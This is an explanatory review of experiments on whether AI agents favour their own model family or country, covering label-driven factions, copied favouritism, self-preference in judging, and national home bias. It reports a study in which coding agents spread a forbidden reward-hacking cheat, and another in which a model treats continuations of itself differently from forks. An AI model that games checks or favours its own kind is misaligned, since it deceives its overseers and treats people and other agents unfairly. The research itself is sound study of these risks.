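If the Ohio retailer's purchasing agent cannot see who built a seller's agent, it can judge only the seller and the offer. Once it sees the builder's name, it might treat some agents as its own kind. Small open-weight models split into groups by name, even when the names are false, in games where taking sides carries no penalty. Three of the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic shared evenly with every group, though two of them copied favouritism once they had a record of other agents practising it. These results concern favouritism, the fourth link between leanings and blocs, but they cover model families and invented groups rather than countries.

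### Games in which nobody gains by taking sides

Del Giudice and colleagues built two games in which all the agents win or lose together, so that any groups that formed would come from what the agents knew about each other.

In the leader-election game, each agent votes for a leader every round. The group wins if at least three-quarters of the votes go to the same candidate within 20 rounds. In the exclusion game, the agents vote on whom to remove, and a removal takes about two-thirds of the votes. The group wins when it shrinks to a set size, for instance from twelve agents to three. An agent loses nothing if the others remove it, and gains nothing if members of its own model family survive.

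Each round, every agent also sends its vote and a short message to two others it chooses. It sees only the messages it receives, so it has to decide whom to persuade and whom to follow.

The groups had 9, 12 or 25 agents from three, four or five families. Four of the families were Google's Gemma, OpenAI's GPT-OSS, Nvidia's Nemotron and Alibaba's Qwen, and the Chinese family GLM joined them in the largest groups. The researchers played each version of each game 50 times and changed what the agents could see:

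- Without labels, agents know each other only by numbers, such as agent_3.
- With true labels, each agent sees its own model family and everyone else's.
- With false labels, the researchers shuffle the names, so a Qwen model might read that it is a Gemma agent.
- With colours, words such as "teal" and "coral" replace the family names.

The false labels are needed because models from the same family often agree anyway. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) measured this in teams of agents that debated exam questions. Pairs from the same family had agreement scores of 0.77 to 0.80, compared with 0.68 to 0.72 for pairs from different families. Shuffling the labels separates this tendency from the effect of the labels themselves.

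### How to tell that a group has split

Suppose agent 1 writes to agent 2 that it is voting for agent 5. The researchers check whether agent 2 votes for agent 5 in the next round. They do this for every message to calculate how often each agent followed each of the others. They then average these rates separately for pairs with the same label and pairs with different labels, and divide the first average by the second. If the averages were 0.6 and 0.4, the ratio would be 1.5. A ratio of 1 would mean that labels made no difference.

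Pairs that never exchanged a message count as zero, so the ratio also rises when agents write mostly to their own group, even if they follow advice from all agents equally readily.

A ratio above 1 does not prove that a group has split, because agents could lean slightly towards their own label without forming separate groups. The researchers therefore also ran a program that sorts agents into clusters by how often they voted alike after a message, without using the labels. A score then measures how well the clusters match the labels, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means an exact match. For example, a group with four families of three agents would score 1 if the program found four clusters, each containing one whole family. The researchers counted a group as split only if both the ratio and this score passed their statistical tests.

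### The agents followed the labels, true or false

The table gives the range of cluster scores across group sizes. The last two columns come from the same games, but the final column compares the clusters with the models' real families instead of the names the agents saw. The third row is a version of the leader election in which the elected agent also answers a difficult science question for the group.

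| Game | No labels | True labels | False labels | False labels, scored by real family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader election | 0.02–0.08 | 0.24–0.53 | 0.18–0.35 | 0.04–0.18 |
| Exclusion | 0.02–0.08 | 0.55–0.76 | 0.55–0.69 | 0.03–0.29 |
| Science questions | 0.00–0.05 | 0.28–0.40 | 0.17–0.31 | 0.07–0.17 |

Without labels, the agents formed no meaningful groups. With true labels, the same-label to different-label ratio was between 1.65 and 2.46 in leader elections and between 2.98 and 4.72 in exclusion games. With false labels, the agents mostly grouped by the names they saw. The highest scores for grouping by real family in the two main games, 0.18 and 0.29, came from nine-agent groups with families of four, three and two. In these groups, giving every agent a false name forces all the members of one real family to share a label, so scoring by real family overlaps with scoring by label.

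In the exclusion game, agents took sides by colour at least as much as by family name. In groups of nine with families of equal size, the score was 0.76 for true family names and 0.82 when each colour stood for one family. It rose to 0.95 when the researchers shuffled the colours across families, so the agents did not need to know anything about Qwen or Gemma to take sides.

They also had little knowledge of their own identity to rely on. When asked without a label which family they belonged to, the models answered correctly only 35% of the time. With a false label, they repeated the false name 78% of the time. One Qwen model labeled as GPT wrote to another agent that "supporting a Qwen representative weakens our collective influence."

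The unlabelled games also give modest evidence about the third link, whether agents can tell who built the agent they are dealing with. Messages from a model's own family were slightly more predictable to it than other messages, so writing style did carry some information about a model's origin. This signal was too weak, or affected the agents' behaviour too little, to produce groups.

These results may partly reflect how little information the games give the agents. An agent that has to choose among eleven others, without knowing who would lead well, may rely on the label because it is the only difference it can see. In the exclusion game, the group wins when the number of agents left equals the size of the smallest family, so an agent can propose keeping one family and removing the rest. Under the leader-election prompt, the leader will speak to humans for the group and pass on their orders,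 which could make it seem important to have a leader from one's own family. A real buyer can compare prices, reviews and delivery dates, and might rely less on the label.

### Nobody checked whether the Chinese families sided together

Del Giudice and colleagues' published scores compare each model family with all the others combined, so they cannot show whether Qwen and GLM agents preferred each other to American-built ones. Qwen and GLM played together only in the groups of 25. In some smaller games, the researchers replaced Gemma with Seed-OSS, from the Chinese company ByteDance, which again put two Chinese families together. They did this to check that the splits did not depend on Gemma, rather than to look for a Chinese bloc.

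The game records could show, with little extra work, whether agents also grouped by country. If Qwen agents followed other Qwen agents 60% of the time, GLM agents 50% and American-built agents 40%, there would be a Chinese camp on top of the family factions. If they followed GLM and American-built agents equally often, there would be only family factions. That second result would still leave some doubt, because the labels named model families but not countries, and a small model might not connect GLM with China.

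### What the splits cost

Labels made the groups slower and less successful. In each cell below, the first figure is for games without labels and the second is for games with true labels. Tokens are the word fragments that models write in.

| Game | Agents | Success | Rounds | Thousands of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader election | 9 | 100% → 96% | 6.9 → 9.8 | 91 → 161 |
| Leader election | 12 | 99% → 86% | 7.2 → 10.5 | 114 → 208 |
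| Leader election | 25 | 99% → 84% | 7.9 → 10.9 | 216 → 403 |
| Exclusion | 9 | 100% → 89% | 12.0 → 13.9 | 166 → 227 |
| Exclusion | 12 | 83% → 50% | 17.3 → 18.8 | 219 → 295 |
| Exclusion | 25 | 8% → 0% | 29.9 → 30.0 | 623 → 711 |
| Science questions | 9 | 82% → 75% | 8.4 → 11.0 | 316 → 346 |
| Science questions | 12 | 72% → 64% | 12.6 → 14.5 | 395 → 430 |

The researchers report that, across the two main games, adding labels increased rounds by 30% and tokens by 55%, and lowered the success rate from 96% to 81%. The success figures leave out the exclusion game with 25 agents, which groups almost never won even without labels.

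Even if agents used labels only to break ties, labels would speed up agreement only if everyone picked the same one, and a group of four equal families has four equally good candidates. The agents spent the extra rounds campaigning. With true labels, about 60% of the messages in the 12-agent leader elections named a family or its developer, compared with none in the unlabelled games.

On one science question, the label influenced whom a Qwen agent supported and then what it believed. The question asked how many of a list of stars a telescope in Chile could detect. The agent had the right answer but voted for another Qwen agent that had a wrong one, reasoning that "Qwen models are usually reliable." In the next round it received the wrong answer from two Qwen agents and adopted it. The group then elected the agent the first had backed, with seven of nine votes, and got the question wrong.

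### Favouritism shrinks when it has a price

Labels can also affect how agents treat each other over a longer period. Lee (2026), in *Human-like in-group bias in instruction-tuned language model agents*, put 20 agents into two groups with the invented names Kappa and Tilon. Over 500 turns, the agents complimented, criticised, gossiped about or cooperated with randomly chosen partners. Agents that could see the labels ended up trusting their own group more, by 0.014 to 0.100 on a scale from 0 to 1, depending on the model, while the difference was close to zero when the labels were hidden. With visible labels, agents complimented and cooperated with their own group somewhat more often, and were neutral towards the other group without becoming more hostile.

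Lee also limited each agent to two valuable cooperative acts in every ten of its turns, and favouritism did not increase. But agents did not have to give up anything else to cooperate, because they could use this allowance only for cooperation. Lee's agents also saw a running list of how much they trusted each of the others. By turn 500, the effect of the label was mixed with the effect of everything that had happened since the first turn.

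Chen separated the two by putting eight agents into two groups with meaningless names and having them play ten rounds. In each round, every agent divided ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other. Each agent then made single decisions, some with the record of those rounds and some without. In one version of the decision, the agent had to give away all ten points, while in the other it could keep as many as it liked.

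Favouritism is the points an agent gives its own group's member minus the points it gives the other, so a split of seven and three scores 4. The label effect is how much favouritism rises when an agent with no record sees the group names. The history effect is how much further it rises when the agent also sees the record.

| Model | Label effect, free | Label effect, costly | History effect, free | History effect, costly |
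|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.23 | 1.84 | 0.42 | 3.77 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.62 | 2.73 | 1.91 | 4.45 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.57 | 2.25 | 0.43 | 7.75 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.00 | −0.08 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.06 | 0.08 |

GPT-5.6 Terra gave nearly everything to its own group when giving was free. This left almost no room for a record to add anything, which explains why the record had only a small effect there. When the model could keep points, the label mattered much less and the record mattered a great deal.

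Chen traced part of the large label effect in the free version to its wording. Without a record, GPT-4.1 mini gave all ten points to one candidate in more than half its decisions. That share fell to 25% when Chen deleted a sentence telling the agent it would receive nothing either way, and to zero when the agent could keep points. The original wording seems to have prompted the model to act out its group membership.

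Chen concludes that a label alone has little effect once a decision requires the agent to give something up. The numbers better support the claim that it has less effect. Suppose an agent keeps four points and gives six away. With a label effect of two points, it gives four to its own group and two to the other, so a stranger with its group's label gets twice as much. A purchasing agent that divided its orders this way would strongly favor its own group.

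*The AI in the Mirror* (2025) also found that identity affects how much models give, though it doesn't always lead to favouritism. The models played a public goods game, in which players choose how much of their own money to put into a shared pot. In the first two studies, telling models that they were playing against themselves changed their contributions in five or six of nine combinations of instructions. When told this, most models gave less if their instructions stressed the common good, and more if their instructions were selfish.

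### Agents copied what they had watched

Chen replaced the real ten rounds with invented ones to find out what in the record caused the favouritism. The table shows favouritism in costly decisions after four scripts. In the last script, each group mostly favoured itself, but the candidate from the agent's own group had always been stingy to the agent and the candidate from the other group had always been generous to it.

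| Model | Groups favoured themselves | Everyone split evenly | Own group favoured the other | Stingy insider, generous outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 5.97 | 1.15 | −5.04 | 4.31 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 8.96 | 0.24 | −9.01 | −8.85 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.61 | 0.02 | −6.72 | −7.51 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.74 | 0.03 | −5.91 | −4.80 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.83 | 0.00 | −3.23 | −4.02 |

In the third script, every model Chen tested favoured the other group after seeing its own group do so, which looks like conformity and is hard to explain by loyalty. The last script shows a limit to this conformity, because all but the weakest models responded more to how an individual had treated them than to that individual's group.

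In live play, GPT-6 Astra split the points evenly in 590 of 592 replies. But every copy of Astra had opened with an even split, so none of them ever saw anything else. After a script in which groups favoured themselves, Astra's favouritism rose to 5.61. Astra was copying the other agents, since its favouritism was 4.96 when the script showed only their choices and 0.23 when it showed only Astra's own past choices.

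Claude Opus 5.5 behaved differently. It copied generosity towards the other group but hardly copied favouritism towards its own. Claude Sonnet 5.5 copied both, so Opus's resistance to copying favouritism is not common to all Anthropic models.

In Chen's account, labels still mattered because agents used them to apply a group's reputation to strangers. When Chen introduced two newcomers known to the agent only by their group names, 13 of the 15 OpenAI models favoured the one from their own group. When the candidates had unfamiliar names and no labels, favouritism almost disappeared, since the agents could no longer connect them with the record. Most sellers in a large market are strangers to most buyers, so this favouritism could spread widely, but only where buyers can see the group names.

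The copying can also start quickly. GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna had history effects of about seven points after two rounds, while other models were still changing after ten or twenty.

Agents also tend to copy the peers they can see in experiments without group labels. In the six games of *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (2026), agents responded more to the peers whose moves they could see than to the rest of the population. They moved towards those peers in every game except one, which rewarded players for choosing differently. In that game they moved away. Agents may therefore leave a group when they can profit from it, as a seller can by undercutting a clique of favoured partners.

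*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) found that one cheat could spread through a team of coding agents after an automated check accepted it, even though the agents rarely cheated when working alone. Their instructions forbade the cheat, but agents that copied it often cited the acceptance as their reason. If a market platform let a discriminatory deal go through, other agents might likewise treat such deals as allowed, though nobody has tested this.

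In *NormGym* (2026), by contrast, agents had to work out unstated rules, and they learned mostly from their own violations. They learned less from seeing others break a rule, and hardly anything from seeing others obey one. One model held a wrong belief while other agents made 173 moves that contradicted it, and dropped it only after breaking the rule itself. A likely reason is that Chen's records stated who gave how many points to whom and which group each belonged to, whereas NormGym's agents had to infer a rule from ordinary good behaviour. Information in real markets is messier than Chen's records, and an agent that saw only its own deals might take a long time to notice that others were favouring their own group.

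The wording of the task also matters. When Chen rewrote the prompt in plain prose, GPT-4.1 mini's history effect fell from 3.77 to −0.10. Only nine of the 15 OpenAI models showed a clear history effect under every wording, so the claim about watched behaviour is best supported for those nine stronger models.

### Whether agents believe their own family more

Agents can also divide over whom they believe. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, tested 12 open-weight Llama, Gemma and Qwen models on questions that each model had already answered correctly alone. Before answering again, the model saw seven other participants give the same wrong answer. The researchers scripted these answers and varied only the labels next to them. The table shows how often the models switched from their correct answer to the majority's wrong one.

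| Label on the wrong majority | Answer only | With written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.3% | 6.7% |
| The model's own family | 16.4% | 8.1% |
| Another family (always GPT) | 6.9% | 4.7% |

The fall from 13.3% to 6.9% is statistically significant, but the rise to 16.4% is not, since chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in twelve. Ten of the 12 models moved in the expected direction, and the rise becomes significant without Llama-3.2-3B, the smallest Llama model, which was unusually easy to sway without labels and less so with any label. But excluding a model after seeing its results makes it easier to get a significant result, so the result for all 12 models is safer to use.

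The models therefore discounted another family more clearly than they trusted their own. GPT's reputation does not explain the discount, because the discount was even larger when the labels were arbitrary. When the majority belonged to "Group Green" and the model to "Group Blue", the rate fell to 4.2%.

Resisting a wrong answer is good, whatever the reason. The harm appeared when Soffer and colleagues replaced one of the seven with a participant who gave the correct answer. If the wrong majority came from the model's own family and the dissenter was labelled GPT, the model followed the majority 21.6% of the time, more often than when nobody dissented. The outsider's correct objection seemed to push the model towards its own family's wrong answer.

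Most of this disappeared when the agents reasoned in writing. The gap between following their own family and following GPT shrank from 9.5 percentage points to 3.4, and results with either family label no longer differed significantly from results with no label. The dissenter from outside also no longer had a significant effect.

Some of Del Giudice and colleagues' agents wrote thousands of words of reasoning and still voted along label lines. The type of question probably explains why reasoning didn't prevent this. A model can check an exam question step by step and find that the majority is wrong, but it can't work out which of twelve numbered agents deserves to lead. Purchasing falls between the two. An agent can work out which offer is cheaper, but it has to judge which seller to trust, and a label can more easily influence that judgement.

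### How far the results apply to real agents

Del Giudice and colleagues used models with about 20 to 35 billion parameters, and Lee used models with 7 to 12 billion. Such models are cheap to run, so companies may well use them for routine negotiation. But they are much weaker than GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, which showed no effect from the labels in Chen's tests.

Favouritism rose with ability across much of the range. Among Chen's OpenAI models, for example, the label effect in the free version was 1.55 for the tiny GPT-4.1 nano and 9.57 for the far stronger GPT-5.6 Terra. But favouritism was absent in Astra, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5. How their developers trained these three models may explain its absence better than general ability does, and a later model could differ again.

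A Claude model also has no reason to favour a group called Gold, as in Chen's tests, but its training data may include plenty of text about Claude. Its lack of bias between colour groups is therefore only indirect evidence about how it would treat an agent with its own family's name. Soffer and colleagues found that arbitrary colours influenced their models more than family names did, which suggests that real names are not especially powerful, but they tested no closed models.

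Refusals may distort tests of this kind. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B declined to divide points between named groups in 23.8% of cases when it had no assigned personality, but in only about 2% when it had one. If the model refused in cases where it would otherwise have discriminated, discarding the refusals will make it look fairer than it is.

Labels and observed behaviour may also work together, with ordinary interaction creating a split and a bias about labels deciding who ends up on each side. Caticha, Sant'Ana and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Discrimination and Polarization in Multi-Agent Systems*, simulated 100 simple agents that exchanged opinions and came to trust those who agreed with them. Even without any bias about labels, the agents split into two opposed camps, but the camps were unrelated to the labels. When the researchers made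 enough agents interpret messages from agents with their own label as more agreeable than they were, the camps lined up with the labels.

The agents in this simulation are equations, not language models. Still, when Caticha and colleagues tested a real language model, its opinions changed in the direction the equations predicted 95% of the time, and its trust did so 86% of the time. Whether a bias as small as the one in Chen's costly decisions could align the camps depends on how many agents share it, and nobody has measured how many of the agents now on the market do.

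### An experiment that would decide

The deciding test would use current models and combine the real and false model family names from Del Giudice and colleagues with the costs and records from Chen. Buying agents built on several families, including Astra, Opus 5.5, Qwen and Kimi, would choose between two sellers of the same lamp. The sellers' messages would differ only in the family name, which would be true, false or absent. Buyers would keep whatever they didn't spend from a fixed budget, so favouring a seller would cost them money.

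The experiment would measure the premium, which is how much more a buyer pays for the lamp when the seller has the name of the buyer's own family. Before some purchases, the buyer would also see a record of 50 earlier deals in which other agents had either treated every family alike or favoured their own.

| What the buyer sees | If labels divide agents | If watched behaviour does |
|---|---|---|
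| Family names, no record | A premium from the first deal | Little or no premium |
| Family names and a record of fair deals | The premium remains | No premium |
| Family names and a record of favouritism | A premium | A large premium |

The fair record is the most informative case. If buyers still paid a premium after 50 fair deals, that would be strong evidence that the name itself divides agents. If they paid 2% extra at first and nothing after the fair record, the name would matter only until they had better information.

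Half of the buyers should write out their reasoning and the other half should answer directly, because labels affected belief much less with reasoning. The researchers should count refusals separately and repeat the whole experiment in several wordings.

A second stage would let the agents trade freely instead of reading invented records. The researchers could add agents told to favour their own family, starting with one in twenty and raising the share in steps. Astra kept its splits even among copies of itself, but it might stop doing so in a market where even a small minority plays favourites. The share at which Astra stopped splitting evenly would show how much favouritism a market can contain and still stay fair.

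## Do agents favour models from their own country?

Splits by model family would produce national blocs only if agents also preferred other families from their own country. Very few researchers have tested this directly. The closest test was small and found no consistent preference for a home country. Larger studies of how models judge people, policies and companies have found prejudices that American and Chinese models often share.

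### Identical code under American and Chinese names

In 2026 an independent researcher had three open-weight models review 63 short pieces of Python code, each in a clean and a buggy version. A tag named the AI model that had supposedly written the code, and the reviewer had to either merge the code into a project or send it for testing. A test would take three minutes, and merging a bug would waste two hours. The code stayed the same while the name changed, so the name caused any change in the decision.

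The table shows how much more likely each reviewer was to merge code under American names than under Chinese ones, in percentage points. The three columns are the languages of the instructions. A negative number means the reviewer favoured Chinese names.

| Reviewer | English | Polish | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B (China) | +2.7 | −1.2 | −3.9 |
| Gemma 4 31B (US) | −2.2 | +0.9 | −1.0 |
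| gpt-oss-120b (US) | +0.6 | +0.4 | +0.7 |

If the reviewers favoured their own countries, Qwen's row would be negative and the other two positive. Only gpt-oss fits this pattern, and its lean is less than one point. Gemma's lean towards Chinese names in English was no larger than the differences between made-up names.

The change in Qwen's preference between English and Chinese could matter in practice, because a Chinese firm's agent will often work in Chinese. But Qwen also leaned slightly towards Chinese names in Polish, which has no connection with China. When the researcher named the author in a sentence instead of a tag, Qwen favoured Chinese names less in Chinese than in Polish. Because the preference depends on where the name appears, it is weak evidence of loyalty.

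Companies' reputations mattered more than their countries. In English, Qwen was 18.9 percentage points more likely to merge when given the name Claude Opus 4.6 than when given no name, and every Anthropic name did better than every Alibaba name. Qwen was least likely to merge when given names from its own family. gpt-oss was most likely to merge when given names from OpenAI, its developer, but least likely when given names from Gemma, another American family.

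Trusting a name may be fair, because a developer's record could be a good reason to skip the test. Given these times, a reviewer should merge without testing only if it thinks the chance of a bug is below 2.5% (3 minutes divided by 120).

The experiment had only one Chinese reviewer, Qwen, so it cannot show whether Qwen's behaviour is typical of Chinese models. All three reviewers were fairly small models with their reasoning switched off. They also judged finished work rather than bargaining with the agent that produced it.

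### Whom agents ask for help

*DecisionBench* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) let agents hand part of a task to another model and recorded which one they chose. The 11 models came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and four Chinese developers.

Some agents favoured models from their own developer. Each agent had ten others to choose from, so if a developer had two models in the pool, each would choose the other 10% of the time by chance. GPT-5.5 chose OpenAI's models 3.65 times as often as expected by chance, and DeepSeek V4 Pro chose DeepSeek's 1.85 times as often, but these ratios come from only 52 and 27 choices. Anthropic's models showed no preference for their own developer, and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose Google's models less often than expected by chance.

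The agents' choices between developers look even less like national blocs. Anthropic's and Google's models received more than their share of requests from every other developer's agents, including the Chinese ones. Gao and colleagues did not swap the models' names, so this could reflect ability, reputation or both.

A model's reputation can also affect how other models from the same country judge it. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), three American models, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, judged one another's writing under true and false names. Scores tended to rise when the writing was labelled as Claude's and fall when it was labelled as Gemini's. In one comparison, Claude's writing scored 60% under its own name and 18% under Gemini's.

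### Why DeepSeek disagreed with Chinese authors

Giovanni Spitale's view that AI nationalism is overhyped is based on a much larger experiment. In *Source framing triggers systematic bias in large language models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025), OpenAI's o3-mini, xAI's Grok 2, DeepSeek Reasoner and a Mistral model wrote a total of 4,800 statements on 24 disputed topics. Each model then rated its agreement with every statement under ten conditions, in which the author was described as, for example, "a person from China" or a named AI model, or was not described at all. This produced 192,000 ratings.

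When no author was named, average agreement was above 90% for every pairing of judge and writer. Agreement fell for all four judges when the author was described as Chinese, with the largest overall drop, 6.2 percentage points, for DeepSeek. On international relations, agreement fell by 24.4 points for DeepSeek, 14.2 for Grok, 4.5 for Mistral (which could be due to chance) and 2.6 for o3-mini.

One statement about Taiwan shows what may have happened. Grok had written that the world should recognise Taiwan as a sovereign, independent state. DeepSeek gave the statement 85% when it was attributed to "a person" and 0% when it was attributed to "a person from China". It reasoned that a Chinese person should follow the One-China principle, Beijing's position that Taiwan is part of China, and so should not support independence.

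DeepSeek marked the statement down because it did not fit a stereotype of what Chinese people believe. Loyalty to Chinese people would have raised DeepSeek's agreement, or at least kept it from falling. Grok also marked down a statement attributed to an American. Its agreement with a statement supporting universal, publicly funded healthcare was 95% when the statement was attributed to "a person" and 0% when it was attributed to "a person from the USA", because the proposal did not match the American system.

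Germani and Spitale suggest that models expect people to share their government's position and judge statements from that position. They also say that post-training may have taught models to repeat official views on sensitive subjects. This second explanation fits DeepSeek's ratings of a statement supporting Taiwan's independence. It gave the statement 50% when no author was named and 0% when told that DeepSeek itself had written it, because the statement contradicted the One-China policy.

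A preference for its own country is unlikely to explain DeepSeek's ratings on the war in Gaza, though they look slightly more like loyalty. DeepSeek agreed 1.2 points more when the author was Chinese and 1.5 points less when the author was American, but Mistral, a French model, shifted in the same directions by similar amounts.

A better test would include equal numbers of statements that follow and oppose Beijing's line. If DeepSeek is stereotyping, attributing a statement to a Chinese author should lower its agreement only when the statement opposes that line. If DeepSeek favours Chinese authors, the attribution should raise its agreement with both kinds. The stereotype probably matters little for the lamp deal, since there is no official line on a factory's price or delivery date. This is an inference, because the statements tested were about politics and public health.

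### When a government backs a policy

In *Geopolitical alignment*, Maxim Chupilkin of the University of Oxford named governments instead of authors. Four models rated two policies from 0 to 100, one creating a shared digital platform for customs paperwork and the other a shared system for reporting cyberattacks. The text stayed the same except for a sentence saying that the United States, the European Union, China or Russia supported the policy. Half the time, the models also had to give a short reason for their score.

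| Model | US-backed, score only | China-backed, score only | US-backed, with reason | China-backed, with reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (US) | 80.5 | 66.6 | 82.2 | 70.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (US) | 72.0 | 54.5 | 72.0 | 53.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (US) | 85.0 | 49.9 | 85.0 | 69.2 |
| DeepSeek Chat (China) | 85.2 | 84.8 | 74.8 | 61.5 |

When the models gave only a score, the American models preferred American backing to Chinese backing by an average of 22.2 points, while DeepSeek preferred it by 0.4. This looks like home bias among the American models, but it could also reflect a reputation that they had learned and DeepSeek had not.

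Comparing the two groups of models can roughly separate these causes. Let *A* be the American-built models' preference for American over Chinese backing, and *C* the same preference among Chinese-built models. If American backing has a better reputation among all the models, both numbers rise, whereas home bias raises *A* and lowers *C*. If home bias is equally strong on both sides, the shared part is (*A* + *C*)/2 and the home bias is (*A* − *C*)/2.

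For scores alone, this gives a shared preference for American backing of 11.3 points and a home bias of 10.9. When the models had to give reasons, *A* was 15.3 and *C* was 13.3, so the shared preference was 14.3 points and the home bias only 1.0. DeepSeek's reasons also resembled the American models'. It raised concerns about data sharing when the backing was Chinese, and wrote that Russian backing "may signal ulterior motives".

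The 10.9 points are the largest sign of home bias in any of these experiments, but they nearly disappeared when the models gave their reasons in a sentence or two. Chupilkin warns that asking for a reason can change a judgement as well as explain it, so neither result necessarily shows a model's true view. The smaller figure is more relevant to agents that reason before acting, though nobody has tested this with an agent at work.

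Even the American models did not single out their own country, rating policies backed by the European Union about as highly as those backed by the United States. Ratings also depended on the subject of the policy. Claude Sonnet marked the China-backed policy down by 8 points for customs paperwork and by about 27 for cybersecurity. Each model gave only ten ratings for each combination of policy, backer and type of answer, and DeepSeek was again the only Chinese model.

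### Judging companies

The lamp retailer's agent would judge a company rather than a government, and a foreign model can judge a company more favourably than a domestic one. Cao, Wang and Yi (2026) compared financial analyses by ChatGPT and DeepSeek and found that ChatGPT was more optimistic about Chinese firms and less accurate in its forecasts for them. The two models did not differ in this way about American firms.

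Missing information seems to have caused the gap. The gap was larger for firms that foreign news covered less than Chinese news did, and it disappeared when the researchers gave the models Chinese news. An American-built purchasing agent might therefore prefer a Zhejiang factory because it lacked information about the factory's problems. Giving the agent a few articles could correct this, but might do little to change a preference based on loyalty.

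*PowerBench* likewise found that bias in requests to shift power pointed the same way in American and Chinese models. *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) found some evidence of a difference. When information in two languages conflicted, models of eastern origin had a weak bias against English that Western models lacked. But both groups tended to favour Chinese, and both were biased against Russian. Trusting Chinese-language text is also different from trusting a Chinese-built agent.

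### Why an agent might favour its own kind

If a larger test did find that Chinese-built agents gave one another better terms, it might be because they found similar agents easier to predict, expected them to have the same goals, or valued their success for its own sake. The cause would determine when the favouritism stopped. An agent that helps another because they share a goal should stop when their interests conflict, as a buyer's and a seller's do over price, but one that values the other's success might still accept a worse price.

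Models rate work higher when they are told it is their own. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten American, Chinese and European models rate sets of story ideas on a seven-point scale. The average score was about 4.9 when the label said "your own selection" and 4.5 when it said "another language model". All ten models showed the effect, and the true source of the selection made almost no difference. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) also found that models favour whichever identity they are told they have. Neither study tested whether a model extends this preference to every model built in the same country, which a national bloc would require.

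#### Similar agents can predict each other

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) studied similarity without naming countries. It used the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. For example, each player might get 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, but if only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. A player always scores more by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both score more if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

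Similarity between the agents can change the calculation. Suppose an agent thinks the other will make the same choice with probability *b*, because the two reason alike, and will otherwise defect. Cooperating then earns 2*b* points on average and defecting earns 1, so cooperating earns more when *b* is above one half. Many philosophers reject this reasoning because one agent's choice does not cause the other's.

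Researchers told nine models how similar the other player was to them, from 0% to 100%. Three Chinese models and three American ones never cooperated at 0% similarity and always did at 100%. All six switched fully to cooperating at a similarity level between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80% similarity, in 70% of its decisions, but never cooperated at 100% similarity.

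Self-interest seems to explain most of this cooperation. The models' written reasoning regularly mentioned their own payoffs but rarely mentioned the welfare of both players. Two agents could therefore look loyal to each other when each was only trying to earn more points.

Agents that chose to cooperate with models they considered similar to themselves might not split by country either. In a later experiment, DeepSeek and four American models read one another's answers to tests of knowledge, moral judgement, personality and decision-making, then rated how similar the others were to themselves. All the ratings were high, at 62% or more. This is weak evidence, though, because only one of the models was Chinese.

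Gemini and Claude cooperated more at high similarity scores even when the scores supposedly came from dice rolls or coin tosses. A claim that two agents are alike, even a false one, might therefore be enough to make them cooperate more.

#### Separating self-interest from concern for others

In *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, Perrault and Wilder (2026) tried to infer why models cooperate from what they do rather than what they write. The models earned credits in an invented environment and shut down if they could not pay for their upkeep. Each model chose between options that gave itself and another model different amounts of credits or preferred tasks. The researchers varied how they described the other model, whether future partners would see the choice, and what was at stake.

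In one comparison, the other model was always a copy of the first with the whole conversation so far, but it was called either a "continuation" or a "fork". GPT-5.6 Sol usually let itself be shut down so that a continuation could receive 10,000 credits, but almost never did so for a fork. The two were equally useful as partners and equally predictable, so the researchers infer that Sol cared more about a copy that sounded closer to itself.

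Sol also gave other models more credits when future partners would see its choices. In another version, the instructions said the test would run many times and that success meant a high average number of credits. Cooperating with a predictable copy would have earned Sol more credits in this version, but Sol became less generous. This is evidence that predictability was not the reason for its generosity.

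GLM 5.3, a Chinese model, behaved much like Sol, an American one. Claude Fable 5.1, also American, differed from both. It was generous to almost every other model, whether or not anyone would see its choices, but less generous to one that spent its spare credits on video games.

Perrault and Wilder present these results mainly to demonstrate their method, because changes in the wording can greatly alter how current models behave. They did not mention where a model was built in any of their descriptions.

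### A test for national loyalty

Researchers could adapt the lamp test proposed for family names to test for favouritism by country, using buying agents from many American and Chinese developers. One seller's agent would come from an unfamiliar American company and the other's from an unfamiliar Chinese one, so that the reputations of Claude or Qwen could not affect the choice.

The researchers would first measure how much more each group of buyers paid to deal with the American-built agent. If American-built buyers paid 30 cents more and Chinese-built buyers paid 20 cents more, the formula used for the policy ratings would give a shared preference of 25 cents and a home bias of 5 cents. A home bias close to zero would need no further explanation.

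If it was larger, the researchers could remove the possible causes one at a time:

| What the buyer learns about both sellers | Cause this removes |
|---|---|
| The platform refunds any late or faulty order | Doubts about quality |
| Both sellers' agents made the same choice as the buyer in 80% of past cases | Greater predictability |
| Both sellers' agents are rewarded only for getting a higher price | Shared goals |
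| The sale is a one-off and nobody else will see the choice | Hope of future favours |

If the home bias fell after one of these changes, that would suggest the cause it removed was contributing to the bias. The researchers should repeat the second change with a similarity score based on dice rolls. If that reduced the bias just as much, the buyers would be responding to reassurance rather than to evidence that they could predict the seller.
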